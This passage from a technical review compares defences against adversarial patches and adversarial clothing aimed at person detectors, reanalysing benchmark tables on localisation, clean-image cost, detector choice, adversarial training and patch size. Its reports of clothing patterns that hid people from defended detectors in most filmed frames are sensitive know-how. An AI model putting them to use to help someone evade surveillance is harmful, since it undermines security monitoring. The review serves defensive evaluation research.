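Zheng and colleagues publish both SmIoU and AP for six defences under five attacks. A rank correlation measures how closely the two scores agree on the order of the defences, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation, calculated from their published figures, is 0.83 for T-SEA, 0.77 for DM-NAP, 0.71 for AdvPatch, and 0.43 for both TC-EGA and GNAP. Six defences are too few for a precise estimate, but all five values are positive, so defences that locate patches better tend to protect people better.

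The tests of APEX by Wang, Ni and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a divergence. They count a patch as located if the IoU between the masks exceeds 0.5. The table compares Jedi and SAC on three attacks, with mAP on Faster R-CNN:

| Attack | Jedi: patches located | SAC: patches located | Jedi: mAP | SAC: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 39.54% | 28.47% | 56.29 | 75.69 |
| AdvPatch | 48.18% | 37.78% | 73.81 | 84.15 |
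| DM-NAP | 4.91% | 6.32% | 72.21 | 60.32 |

Under seven of the eight attacks in that study, the defence that located more patches had the lower mAP. Location is still relevant, because APEX located the most patches under every attack and had the highest mAP under seven of them. But under T-SEA, APEX located 50 percentage points more of the patches than SAC, and its mAP was only about four points higher.

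Jing and colleagues found a case in which the defence that was better at locating patches led to worse object detection. On one naturalistic patch, Jedi had a recall of 34.62% and SAC 0.67%, but mAP was 68.22 with Jedi, 72.41 with SAC and 72.23 without a defence. Their recall score ignores pixels wrongly marked as part of a patch, so a mask over the entire image would score 100%. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that a very wide mask would inflate the score, and they consider it alongside mAP for this reason.

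### The cost on clean images

A defence that masks ordinary background also damages images with no patch in them. Zheng and colleagues measured the AP for people on clean images with each of 11 detectors:

| Defence | Mean AP | Largest loss on any detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | – |
| SAC | 92.70 | 0.00 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 0.03 (DDETR) |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 0.13 (DDETR) |
| PAD | 91.41 | 5.00 (YOLOv7) |
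| Zmask | 90.99 | 2.47 (YOLOv2) |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 8.38 (YOLOv7) |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 7.52 (DDETR) |
| LGS | 86.64 | 9.94 (CenterNet) |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 15.92 (DDETR) |

The three defences that barely reduce accuracy on clean images learned to recognise patches from examples. They rarely mistake anything else for a patch, but they can miss unfamiliar patches almost completely, as SAC did with GNAP (SmIoU 0.07). PAD and NutNet look for anything that differs from its surroundings or from normal images, which can include ordinary objects.

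The losses on clean images also affect the scores under attack. DIFFender lowered the AP against GNAP from 73.48 to 67.51, although it located those patches slightly better than NAPGuard did. This loss of about six points is close to DIFFender's average loss on clean images, so the damage it does to images even without a patch could account for all of it.

How much a loss of accuracy on clean images matters depends on how often attacks occur. NutNet's mean AP is 0.59 points higher than NAPGuard's under attack and 3.27 points lower on clean images. If AP averaged simply over images, which is only roughly true, NutNet would have the higher overall AP only where more than 85% of images contained a patch. Few cameras record patches that often, but owners who care far more about missing one deliberate intruder than about missing many passers-by would weigh the two scores differently.

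### What to paint over the patch

A defence has to fill the area it masks. In the benchmark's comparison of black, grey and inpainted filling, the choice of filling mattered much less than the choice of defence, which makes sense because filling can't affect a patch that the mask has missed.

Jedi inpaints the masked area from the edge inwards, setting each pixel to a weighted average of nearby pixels outside the mask. If the mask leaves a rim of the patch uncovered, this can spread the patch's colours back into the masked area. DIFFender inpaints with a diffusion model, which takes much longer. Zheng and colleagues consider exact restoration unnecessary, since the defence only has to remove the patch's effect.

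In APEX, Wang, Ni and colleagues fill the hole left by the removed patch with LaMa, an inpainting network that continues the surrounding structures. They chose it over diffusion models, which are slower and may invent content. They also widen the mask slightly so that it covers the patch's border and the repair blends in better.

The benchmark's filling test measured only the AP for people, so it couldn't show whether a detector labels the black rectangle itself as some other object, a problem Ma and colleagues observed with PAD.

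### Scoring alarms

A defence can also be useful without restoring the missing person, if it alerts someone to the attack. An alarm only needs to decide correctly whether the image contains a patch, so it doesn't need an accurate mask. The relevant scores are the share of attacks and the share of clean images that set it off.

In 2023, *Fight Fire with Fire* scored defences this way. Its own method looks for faint boxes that the detector would normally discard and places a "canary" next to them, for example a picture of a zebra that the detector recognises only when no adversarial patch interferes. If the detector misses the zebra, the alarm goes off. A second pattern, the "woodpecker", counteracts the patch, and the alarm goes off if a new person appears in the output. The tests used 8,760 attacked images and 6,071 distinct clean ones:

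| Method | F1 | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Canary and woodpecker together | 0.964 | 5.5% |
| Canary alone | 0.948 | 4.9% |
| Woodpecker alone | 0.885 | 1.4% |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.807 | 28.2% |
| LGS | 0.622 | 5.8% |
| SAC | 0.445 | 0.4% |

SAC's low F1 comes from missed attacks. After retraining on two attack methods, it scored 0.828 on attacks classed as known and 0.037 on the rest.

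F1 depends on the mix of attacked and clean images, and attacks are much rarer in normal use than in this test. If a camera records 10,000 clean frames and 10 attacked ones, a false alarm rate of 5.5% produces 550 false alarms. Even if the method catches all 10 attacks, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real and its F1 is below 0.04. The woodpecker alone would raise 140 false alarms and might be the better choice, despite its lower F1 in the test.

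*SpaNN* (2025) avoids relying on a single threshold by plotting detected attacks against false alarms over a range of settings. Its method examines how clusters of strong activations in the detector's first layer change as the definition of "strong" changes, and a small network turns this into an alarm score. *SpaNN* also separates attacks that hide at least one object from attacks that fail. With one naturalistic DM-NAP patch per person on INRIA-Person images, the share of correct decisions was as follows:

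| Method | Successful attacks and clean images | Failed attacks and clean images |
|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Jedi | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| NAPGuard | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Jedi detects failed attacks no better than chance because, in this test, it raises an alarm only if masking changes the detector's output. When a patch has failed to hide anyone, masking it may change nothing. Such an alarm can still protect people, but it gives no early warning of an attacker who is trying out patches.

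NAPGuard's score of 0.66 is much worse than the patch AP of 98.66 that Wu and colleagues report for DM-NAP patches. If half of the images were clean and NAPGuard raised no false alarms, 0.66 would mean that it detected only 32% of the attacks. The change of metric probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The tests also used different images and pasted the patches differently, so a high patch AP on one dataset doesn't guarantee reliable alarms on another.

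Converting a mask into an alarm also involves choices. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoned training images in military applications, uses the highest remaining value in PAD's heat map as the alarm score for an image. But PAD rescales each image's heat map separately, so even a clean image has a hottest point. The rescaling helps PAD find the most suspicious region within an image, but it makes values harder to compare between images, as an alarm requires.

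A defence can also lose less accuracy on clean images if it edits an image only after an alarm has gone off. ADAV, the defence for vehicles in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), first checks whether the current image is consistent with earlier ones. If it isn't, ADAV traces the inconsistency to regions of 20 × 20 pixels and paints the most suspicious ones a neutral colour. The small regions limit how much of the scene the detector loses when ADAV picks the wrong place.

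## How the choice of detectors and the averaging change the ranking

The benchmark's mean APs combine results from 11 detectors. Zheng and colleagues attacked each detector with eight kinds of hiding patch optimised against it, put nine defences in front of it one at a time, and averaged the AP for people over the attacks. The table gives these averages to one decimal place. The last row gives each defence's lowest AP across all combinations of attack and detector.

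| Detector | None | NutNet | PAD | NAPGuard | LGS | Ad-YOLO | SAC | Jedi | Zmask | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 51.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.4 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 85.1 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 | 69.2 |
| YOLOv4 | 40.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 | 86.6 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 69.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 46.0 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
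| YOLOv7 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 56.5 |
| SSD | 16.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 48.5 | 46.8 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 50.8 |
| CenterNet | 14.7 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 61.9 | 50.3 | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 38.4 |
| RetinaNet | 25.8 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 63.1 | 62.2 | 59.3 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 28.9 | 86.8 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 57.2 | 69.1 |
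| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 | 84.0 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 68.9 |
| DDETR | 4.6 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 42.4 | 46.3 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Mean | 30.7 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
| Lowest | – | 55.8 | 41.0 | 46.9 | 29.6 | 26.6 | 20.6 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 12.0 |

NutNet has the highest mean AP (76.53), just ahead of PAD (76.12) and NAPGuard (75.94). Without a defence, the mean is 30.74. NutNet's lead is much larger in the worst case, where it scores 55.79 against 46.93 for NAPGuard and 40.99 for PAD. Zheng and colleagues conclude that NutNet performs best overall.

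### What a lead of 0.6 points can support

The table has no error bars, but the results for individual detectors give some idea of the uncertainty. NutNet scores higher than NAPGuard on six detectors and lower on five. It is 8.81 points ahead on DDETR and 14.08 points behind on YOLOv7. If the 11 detectors were a random sample of the detectors that someone might want to protect, the standard error of the average difference would be about 2.0 points, more than three times the difference. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −4 to +5 points. This estimate is rough, because five of the detectors belong to the YOLO family and are likely to behave alike.

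The patches are another source of uncertainty, because the dataset contains only one for each combination of attack and detector. An optimiser that started from different random noise would produce a different patch, which might be easier or harder to find. To measure this variation, an evaluator would have to repeat each optimisation several times.

The 0.6-point lead therefore shows only that NutNet did slightly better on these patches. It barely helps predict which defence would do better on a twelfth detector.

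Larger gaps in the table are more reliable. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each beat LGS on 10 of the 11 detectors. LGS beats the other five defences on every detector except YOLOv7, where SAC and Ad-YOLO are slightly better.

### Different ways to average the same results

The order of the top three defences depends on which detectors are included and how they are weighted. All the figures below come from the published results, and the best score in each row is in bold.

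| How the scores are combined | NutNet | PAD | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AP, all 11 detectors | **76.5** | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| Mean AP, five YOLO models | 76.3 | 77.5 | **80.3** |
| Mean AP, six other detectors | **76.7** | 74.9 | 72.3 |
| Mean AP, without CenterNet and DDETR | 78.2 | 77.9 | **79.3** |
| Mean AP, without YOLOv7 | **77.8** | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| Median AP over detectors | **80.9** | 76.0 | 77.7 |
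| Mean rank among the nine defences (lower is better) | 2.36 | 2.18 | **2.09** |
| Lowest AP for any attack and detector | **55.8** | 41.0 | 46.9 |
| Lowest AP on each detector, averaged | **69.3** | 66.1 | 64.7 |

The order of the three defences reverses when only the YOLO models are counted. Removing only DDETR or only CenterNet puts NAPGuard first, and removing only YOLOv4 puts PAD first. NutNet stays first when any one of the other eight detectors is removed, though without RetinaNet it leads NAPGuard by only 0.002 points.

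The choice of detectors gives some kinds more weight than others. Five of the 11 are YOLO models and only one, DDETR, is transformer-based, so YOLO models make up five elevenths of the mean and transformers one eleventh. If the YOLO models, the other one-stage detectors, the two-stage detectors and DDETR each counted for a quarter, NutNet's mean would be 75.6, PAD's 74.8 and NAPGuard's 73.0. Neither weighting is right for everyone. Someone whose system runs YOLOv5 can ignore the overall mean and use the YOLOv5 row, where NAPGuard leads with 83.88.

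NAPGuard has the best mean rank because it has the highest AP on five detectors, compared with four for NutNet and two for PAD. NutNet is in the top three on every detector except YOLOv7, where it is eighth. Ranks ignore the size of each difference, so NutNet's 0.03-point deficit to PAD on SSD affects its mean rank as much as a ten-point deficit would.

NutNet's lead in worst-case AP depends less on the choice of detectors than its lead in mean AP. It keeps the highest minimum whichever single detector is left out, and also on the YOLO models alone (59.34, against 56.48 for PAD and 47.48 for NAPGuard). Second place depends more on which detectors are included. PAD's minimum of 40.99 comes from CenterNet, and its lowest AP on any other detector is 53.67, which is above NAPGuard's overall minimum.

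A minimum also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. SAC's minimum AP across the eight attacks in the main table is 20.62, but Zheng and colleagues report an AP of 4.17 against AdvCloak, which they tested separately in the benchmark's supplementary material. The minimum is still closer than the mean to the real risk for a system facing a deliberate attacker, who can choose the most effective patch.

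### Why results differ between detectors

In this benchmark, changing the detector also changes the patches. NAPGuard may do worse on CenterNet than on YOLOv4 because patches optimised against CenterNet look less like NAPGuard's training examples, or because CenterNet detects objects less accurately when parts of the image are black. The scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

In at least one case, the choice of patch affected a defence's score. On YOLOv2, NAPGuard's AP was 72.87 against T-SEA but only 47.48 against TC-EGA, a texture attack. According to Zheng and colleagues, the TC-EGA patch for YOLOv2 differed statistically from the patches that other attacks produced for that detector. A defence trained on example patches might easily miss such a patch.

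Running every detector on the same patches would help isolate the detector's contribution. Most patches would then be weaker, so this test could supplement the white-box test but not replace it.

Zmask uses the detector's own features, so changing the detector also changes the mask. It ranks fifth on YOLOv3, with 77.26, and last on DDETR, with 30.73. This is the largest range among the nine defences, though the attacks also damaged DDETR more than any other detector.

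### Weak attacks make averages hard to read

Without a defence, the mean AP under attack ranges from 4.56 on DDETR to 65.14 on YOLOv7. A high AP with a defence may therefore mean only that the attack was weak. Jedi, for example, raises AP by less than five points on YOLOv7, to 69.99, and by 33 points on DDETR, to 37.75.

YOLOv7's high baseline may reflect attack methods that were poorly tuned for it rather than good resistance to patches. An attacker who spent more time on tuning might do far better.

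NutNet scored 63.66 on YOLOv7, slightly worse than no defence. This is probably because it masks ordinary background, which lowers YOLOv7's AP on clean images by more than eight points. The patches do so little damage to YOLOv7 that removing them cannot make up for this loss. DIFFender had the same problem and scored 56.53.

One way to take account of the baseline is to calculate how much of the lost AP a defence recovers:

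share recovered = (AP with defence − AP without defence) / (AP on clean images − AP without defence)

Zheng and colleagues report an AP on clean images of 95.58 for YOLOv7 and 92.23 for DDETR, so the attacks lowered AP by about 30 points on YOLOv7 and about 88 on DDETR. A defence can be scored by the share of this loss it recovers, where 0% means that it made no difference and 100% means that it restored the clean score. By this measure Jedi did better on DDETR, where it recovered 38%, than on YOLOv7, where it recovered 16%, even though its AP was higher on YOLOv7. NutNet's result on YOLOv7 was −5%, which means that AP was slightly lower with the defence than without it.

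The ranking by this measure also depends on how the results are averaged. Calculating it for each detector and then averaging gives 72.3% for NAPGuard, 71.2% for PAD and 70.1% for NutNet. Calculating it from the overall means gives 73.9% for NutNet, 73.2% for PAD and 73.0% for NAPGuard.

The two calculations differ because averaging the shares gives a point of AP on YOLOv7 almost three times the weight of a point on DDETR. NutNet's poor result on YOLOv7 therefore lowers its average considerably. Without YOLOv7, NutNet would rank first with 77.6%, ahead of NAPGuard (75.3%) and PAD (74.8%). Dividing by the AP lost to the attack makes strong and weak attacks easier to compare, but it also magnifies small differences where the attack did little damage.

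The published baselines may also be wrong or cover a different set of attacks. In another table, Zheng and colleagues give the undefended AP for five of the eight main attacks, and these average 51.9. Even if the other three attacks reduced AP to zero, the average over all eight would be 32.4, still above the 30.74 in the main table. Under the same five attacks, NutNet averages 76.5 and SAC 61.0, almost exactly their scores in the main table, so the mismatch seems to affect only the baselines. Until the mismatch is explained, the defended APs are safer to use than the shares recovered.

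### Speed

The three leading defences are so close in AP that speed can be a better reason to choose between them. Zheng and colleagues measured about 44 milliseconds per image for SAC, the fastest defence, 62 for Ad-YOLO and 71 for NutNet. PAD took about 30 seconds, more than 400 times as long as NutNet.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about one metre in 71 milliseconds and more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. PAD is therefore too slow for driving or live surveillance, whatever its AP. It could still be useful for examining footage after an incident.

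NutNet would not keep up with ordinary video at 30 frames per second either, because at 71 milliseconds per image it could process only about 14. Faster hardware might close this gap. The benchmark measures inference time per image, which could include the detector's own processing time, so NutNet may add less than 71 milliseconds of delay.

Slow defences also take a long time to evaluate. At 30 seconds per image, running PAD once on the dataset's 37,600 test images would take about 13 days on one machine.

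### Which defences enter the comparison

All nine defences in the main table try to remove the patch from the image, and the two certified defences that the benchmark tested separately also leave the detector's weights unchanged. None of the 11 uses adversarial training to make the detector robust. The benchmark also omits feature norm clipping and other methods that limit a patch's effect inside the network. NutNet's first place therefore covers only defences that try to remove the patch. APEX, the 2026 defence by Wang, Ni and colleagues, is also of this type but is too recent to have been included.

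Adversarial training is an important omission because *PBCAT*, presented at the same 2025 conference as the benchmark, reports large gains from it. The method trains a detector on images that contain both small patches and faint noise. For each training image, it goes through these steps:

1. Each labelled object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The patch is a square at a random position near the centre of the object's box, with sides 28% as long as the box's diagonal. For a person who fills a box of 100 × 200 pixels, the square is about 63 pixels wide and covers a fifth of the box.
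2. The method divides the square into 64 smaller ones and calculates how strongly the pixels in each affect the detector's error. It keeps the 32 with the strongest effect.
3. It changes the pixels in those 32 squares by up to 64/255 of their range, and all the pixels in the image by up to 4/255, in the directions that increase the error.
4. It adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

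The random position prevents the detector from using the patch to work out where the object's box should be. To save time, the method calculates the changes to the image and to the weights in the same backward pass and reuses each batch of images eight times. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics processors. The trained detector runs as fast as before because it needs no extra step for each image.

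The faint noise is meant to protect against textures that cover a whole person. It covers everything but leaves objects recognisable. Training on larger patches didn't work. Doubling the width of the square patch reduced AP against a texture attack from 50.8 to 24.6, perhaps because such a large patch hides too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

Against AdvPatch, a detector trained on square patches alone had an AP of 35.4, no better than an ordinary detector. Adding the noise raised the AP to 72.8, and selecting the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6.

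### How PBCAT compares with other defences

*PBCAT* tested defences on Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. The attacks included AdvPatch on INRIA-Person photographs and two texture attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT (whose patterns look like camouflage), on a computer-generated person placed in front of 130 backgrounds. All the attacks were adaptive, meaning that their patterns were optimised against each defence with knowledge of how it works. AdvOD, the strongest earlier adversarial training method in the comparison, trains with only faint noise.

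| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT has the highest AP against all three attacks and loses less than a point on clean photographs. Its lead is largest against textures, where every defence without adversarial training failed almost completely. Against AdvPatch the lead is smaller, at 13 points over Jedi, the best of those defences. The paper's text calls SAC the best, which would make the lead 20 points, but its table gives Jedi a higher score. The score for AdvTexture also varies within the paper, from 60.2 to 63.3, but this doesn't affect PBCAT's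 lead.

Five of these defences also appear in the benchmark, but in a very different order. On Faster R-CNN, Zheng and colleagues rank them NAPGuard, LGS, Ad-YOLO, Jedi and SAC. Under AdvPatch in the *PBCAT* tests, the order is Jedi, SAC, NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and LGS. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.6. The attacker's knowledge of the defence is probably a major reason for the difference, but the two studies also used different attacks and different versions of some defences. For example, Zheng and colleagues replaced LGS's smoothing with masking, and *PBCAT* rebuilt Ad-YOLO around Faster R-CNN.

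PBCAT's results also vary between detectors, as tests on FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR show:

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

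Against AdvPatch, PBCAT adds 54 points to the AP of DN-DETR but only four to that of FCOS, where the attack was much weaker even without the defence. On FCOS, PBCAT defends better against AdvTexture than against the other texture, but on DN-DETR it does much worse against AdvTexture, so testing only one of these detectors would give a misleading picture of which texture is more dangerous.

### What including PBCAT might change

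PBCAT would probably top the benchmark's Faster R-CNN results if someone tested it on the benchmark's images. It had an AP of 90.9 against T-SEA patches and 86.3 against naturalistic patches, both optimised against an ordinary Faster R-CNN. NAPGuard leads those benchmark results with 85.81, although the two studies used different images.

Testing PBCAT on patches optimised against the original detector would favour it unfairly, because adversarial training changes the detector's weights and the patches would no longer be white-box attacks. A fair comparison needs new patches optimised against the retrained detector, which is how PBCAT's score of 77.6 against AdvPatch was obtained. That score is lower than the benchmark scores of NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard on Faster R-CNN, but those defences faced patches made without knowledge of them. NAPGuard's AP was only 47.0 when the attacker took the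 defence into account.

Including PBCAT would also make the overall mean impossible to calculate for now. The method starts from a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and no such network was available for the YOLO models, which are five of the benchmark's 11 detectors. Faster R-CNN is the only detector that both studies used.

The *PBCAT* comparison is also incomplete because it leaves out NutNet and PAD, the two defences with the highest means in the benchmark. PBCAT's lead over earlier methods is therefore not direct evidence of how it compares with those two. Testing PBCAT, NutNet and PAD on Faster R-CNN, with new patches optimised against each, would fill the most important gap. The test could also include a PBCAT-trained detector with NutNet in front of it, because an owner who can retrain the detector can use both.

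## How patch size, shape and appearance change the results

PBCAT's lead over other defences was largest against adversarial clothes, which cover far more of a person than an ordinary patch. A larger pattern influences the detector more. It also hides more of the person, so even a defence that removes it completely leaves the detector less to recognise.

### Patches one and a half times as wide

Zhang and colleagues began their study of adversarial clothes by changing only the size of a patch. They tested feature norm clipping (FNC), which doesn't depend on the size of the patch. They pasted AdvPatch patches onto the people in INRIA-Person photographs and set the length of each edge with this formula:

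edge = 0.2 × κ × diagonal of the person's box

The relative size κ ranged from 1 to 1.5. For a person who fills a box of 100 × 200 pixels, the patch's edge grows from 45 to 67 pixels across this range, and its coverage of the box grows from 10% to 22.5%. Every patch was 300 × 300 pixels before scaling, so the larger ones gave the optimiser no extra pixels to adjust.

At κ = 1, Faster R-CNN with FNC had an AP of more than 53 against every patch, compared with 37.30 without a defence. FNC kept the AP above 60 at all patch sizes when the attacker had optimised the patch against the undefended detector. But when the attacker had optimised it against the detector with FNC, the AP fell quickly as the patch grew, and at κ = 1.5 FNC no longer gave any clear benefit.

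In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the detection of people less well. A large patch is easier to find, but blacking it out leaves less of the person visible to the detector.

### From a patch to a set of clothes

A person carrying a large board is conspicuous, so Zhang and colleagues enlarged the pattern more naturally by putting it on clothes. They optimised every pixel of a rendered person's shirt and trousers using 376 backgrounds, then tested the result on 130 others. At each optimisation step, they shifted the pattern at random by up to a tenth of its size, because printed cloth never sits exactly where it was designed to.

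The table compares AP on Faster R-CNN for the benchmark's patches and for these clothes. The random pattern is a control that shows how well the detector finds people in clothes with an unoptimised pattern.

| Defence | Benchmark patches | Clothes, random pattern | Clothes, adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.37 | 88.52 | 0.03 |
| NAPGuard | 85.81 | 87.35 | 0.08 |
| LGS | 80.55 | 89.21 | 0.87 |
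| Jedi | 68.08 | 88.65 | 5.32 |
| SAC | 65.78 | 48.46 | 0.43 |

The random-pattern control shows that busy clothes alone don't hide someone from the detector. It also exposes a separate fault in SAC, which cut the AP from 88.52 to 48.46 when there was no attack. SAC probably classified the random pattern as a patch and blacked out most of the person.

The drop from the first column to the last has more than one cause. The clothes were a much stronger attack even without a defence, and the test used rendered people instead of photographs. One attack, TC-EGA, allows a closer comparison because it was designed for clothes but the benchmark uses it as an ordinary patch. As a patch, it left the undefended detectors with a mean AP of 44.41. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method,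 under the name AdvTexture, to cover a rendered person's clothes, and the AP of an undefended Faster R-CNN was 0.21. Much of the extra damage therefore seems to come from covering more of the person.

The pattern worked against all four defences in the table, even though the attacker had optimised it against the undefended detector. Adversarial training held up against that pattern, with an AP of 62.65, but AP fell to 5.97 when the attacker optimised a new pattern against the retrained detector.

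### One outfit against nine defences

Each of these patterns was resisted by at least one defence, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues optimised a single pattern against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one, and the one with FNC. They had this "ensemble" pattern and three others printed on cloth and tailored into shirts and trousers, then filmed two actors turning round in each set.

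The middle columns show the share of frames in which the detector missed the person (lower is better). The last column shows the AP for the ensemble pattern in the rendered test (higher is better).

| Defence | Filmed: clothes made for the undefended detector | Filmed: ensemble clothes | Rendered: ensemble clothes, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% | 0.19 |
| SAC | 96.09% | 96.09% | 0.60 |
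| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 96.09% | 0.60 |
| FNC | 95.31% | 98.44% | 3.71 |
| APE | 92.19% | 94.53% | 0.36 |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 87.50% | 17.24 |
| UDF | 72.66% | 81.25% | 1.65 |
| LGS | 28.12% | 82.81% | 1.19 |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 69.53% | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% | 11.08 |

The ensemble clothes succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against each of the nine defences, including seven not used to optimise them. Adversarial training, IDBD and LGS worked fairly well against the clothes made for the undefended detector, so the claim that clothes break every defence depends on the ensemble clothes.

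The attack success rate is exactly the same with SAC or NAPGuard as with no defence, and this is also true for the other two sets of clothes. All the published rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test used 128 frames. If either defence had masked anything that affected detection, the result would probably have changed on at least one frame. Both defences therefore probably failed to detect the clothes at all.

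Jedi has the best AP in the rendered test but only the fifth-lowest attack success rate on filmed footage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that its high AP depended on the unrealistic rendering.

The clothes were least effective from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. From directly in front, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Most defences worked better as the person moved away, but Jedi and adversarial training did not. The adversarially trained detector is worse at finding small objects, which could explain its decline with distance. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 86.2% for a more recent camouflage clothing pattern, tested on detectors that included the newer YOLO26.

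### Is clothing a fair test of a patch defence?

*PBCAT* describes adversarial clothing as a different threat model from patches, and there are good reasons to separate them. Neither SAC nor NAPGuard was built for clothes, since SAC's shape-completion step looks for squares of a few fixed sizes and NAPGuard was trained on images of small patches. Masking also seems a poor defence in principle, because blacking out a shirt and trousers leaves only the head, hands and shoes visible.

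But masking can sometimes work against clothes. Zhang, Chang and colleagues ran several defences on videos of people wearing two older outfits, made with the AdvTexture and AdvCaT attacks. The attackers had optimised both against an undefended Faster R-CNN. The scores are AP on 192 frames for each outfit:

| Defence | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT clothes (camouflage) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 5.94 |
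| NAPGuard | 12.96 | 4.62 |
| SAC | 60.80 | 5.94 |
| Jedi | 80.36 | 92.85 |
| LGS | 0.44 | 98.83 |
| Adversarial training | 99.01 | 100.00 |

Jedi restored most of the detections for both the AdvTexture and AdvCaT outfits, but it failed in 78.91% of frames against clothes that Zhang, Hu and colleagues made to fool the same detector without a defence. LGS failed on one of the two outfits and worked almost perfectly on the other. A defence's results on one set of clothes are evidently a poor guide to its results on another. The clothes by Zhang, Hu and colleagues may have been harder to defend against because their pattern was unconstrained, while an AdvTexture pattern has to repeat like wallpaper and an AdvCaT pattern has to resemble camouflage.

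If a defence claims only to stop small, localised patches, failing against adversarial clothing doesn't disprove that claim. Clothing is still a fair test of whether an intruder could walk past a camera unnoticed, since the intruder chooses what to wear. Evaluators could address both questions by increasing the coverage in steps, as in the FNC experiment, and reporting the size at which each defence stops working.

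### Square, rectangular, round and dog-shaped patches

The benchmark's test of shape is much weaker than these tests of size, because every shape comes from a different attack. Zheng and colleagues report the following AP for people, with higher scores meaning better protection:

| Defence | Square (T-SEA) | Rectangle (AdvCloak) | Circle (AdvSticker) | Dog (UPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 81.94 | 64.14 | 83.12 | 82.83 |
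| PAD | 79.85 | 59.04 | 78.58 | 84.19 |
| NAPGuard | 78.54 | 52.21 | 75.49 | 74.09 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.21 | 18.29 | 61.35 | 69.38 |
| SAC | 48.89 | 4.17 | 40.42 | 52.36 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles, because it draws rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches. Their figures contradict the claim about rectangles, since NAPGuard's lowest score by far is on the rectangular patch, AdvCloak. All nine defences in the benchmark did worst on AdvCloak, including PAD and NutNet, which don't depend on a particular patch shape, so AdvCloak is probably just a stronger attack.

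NAPGuard loses three to four points on the circle and the dog compared with the square, while NutNet gains about one. NAPGuard's loss is consistent with irregular shapes being slightly harder to defend against. But the boxes can't be much of a problem for the circle, because a tight square box covers the whole circle and only 21% of the box lies outside it.

AdvSticker, the circular patch, was designed to make an image classifier report a chosen class, and Zheng and colleagues set that class to "person". Some of the drop in AP may therefore come from false detections of people rather than missed ones. A proper test of shape would use the same attack to optimise a square, a circle and a rectangle of equal area against the same detector.

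### Do naturalistic patches really get past defences?

Naturalistic patches were originally meant to fool human observers. Because people could easily notice earlier patches, *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) introduced the attack that the benchmark calls GNAP. GNAP generates its images with a generative adversarial network, whereas DM-NAP uses a diffusion model.

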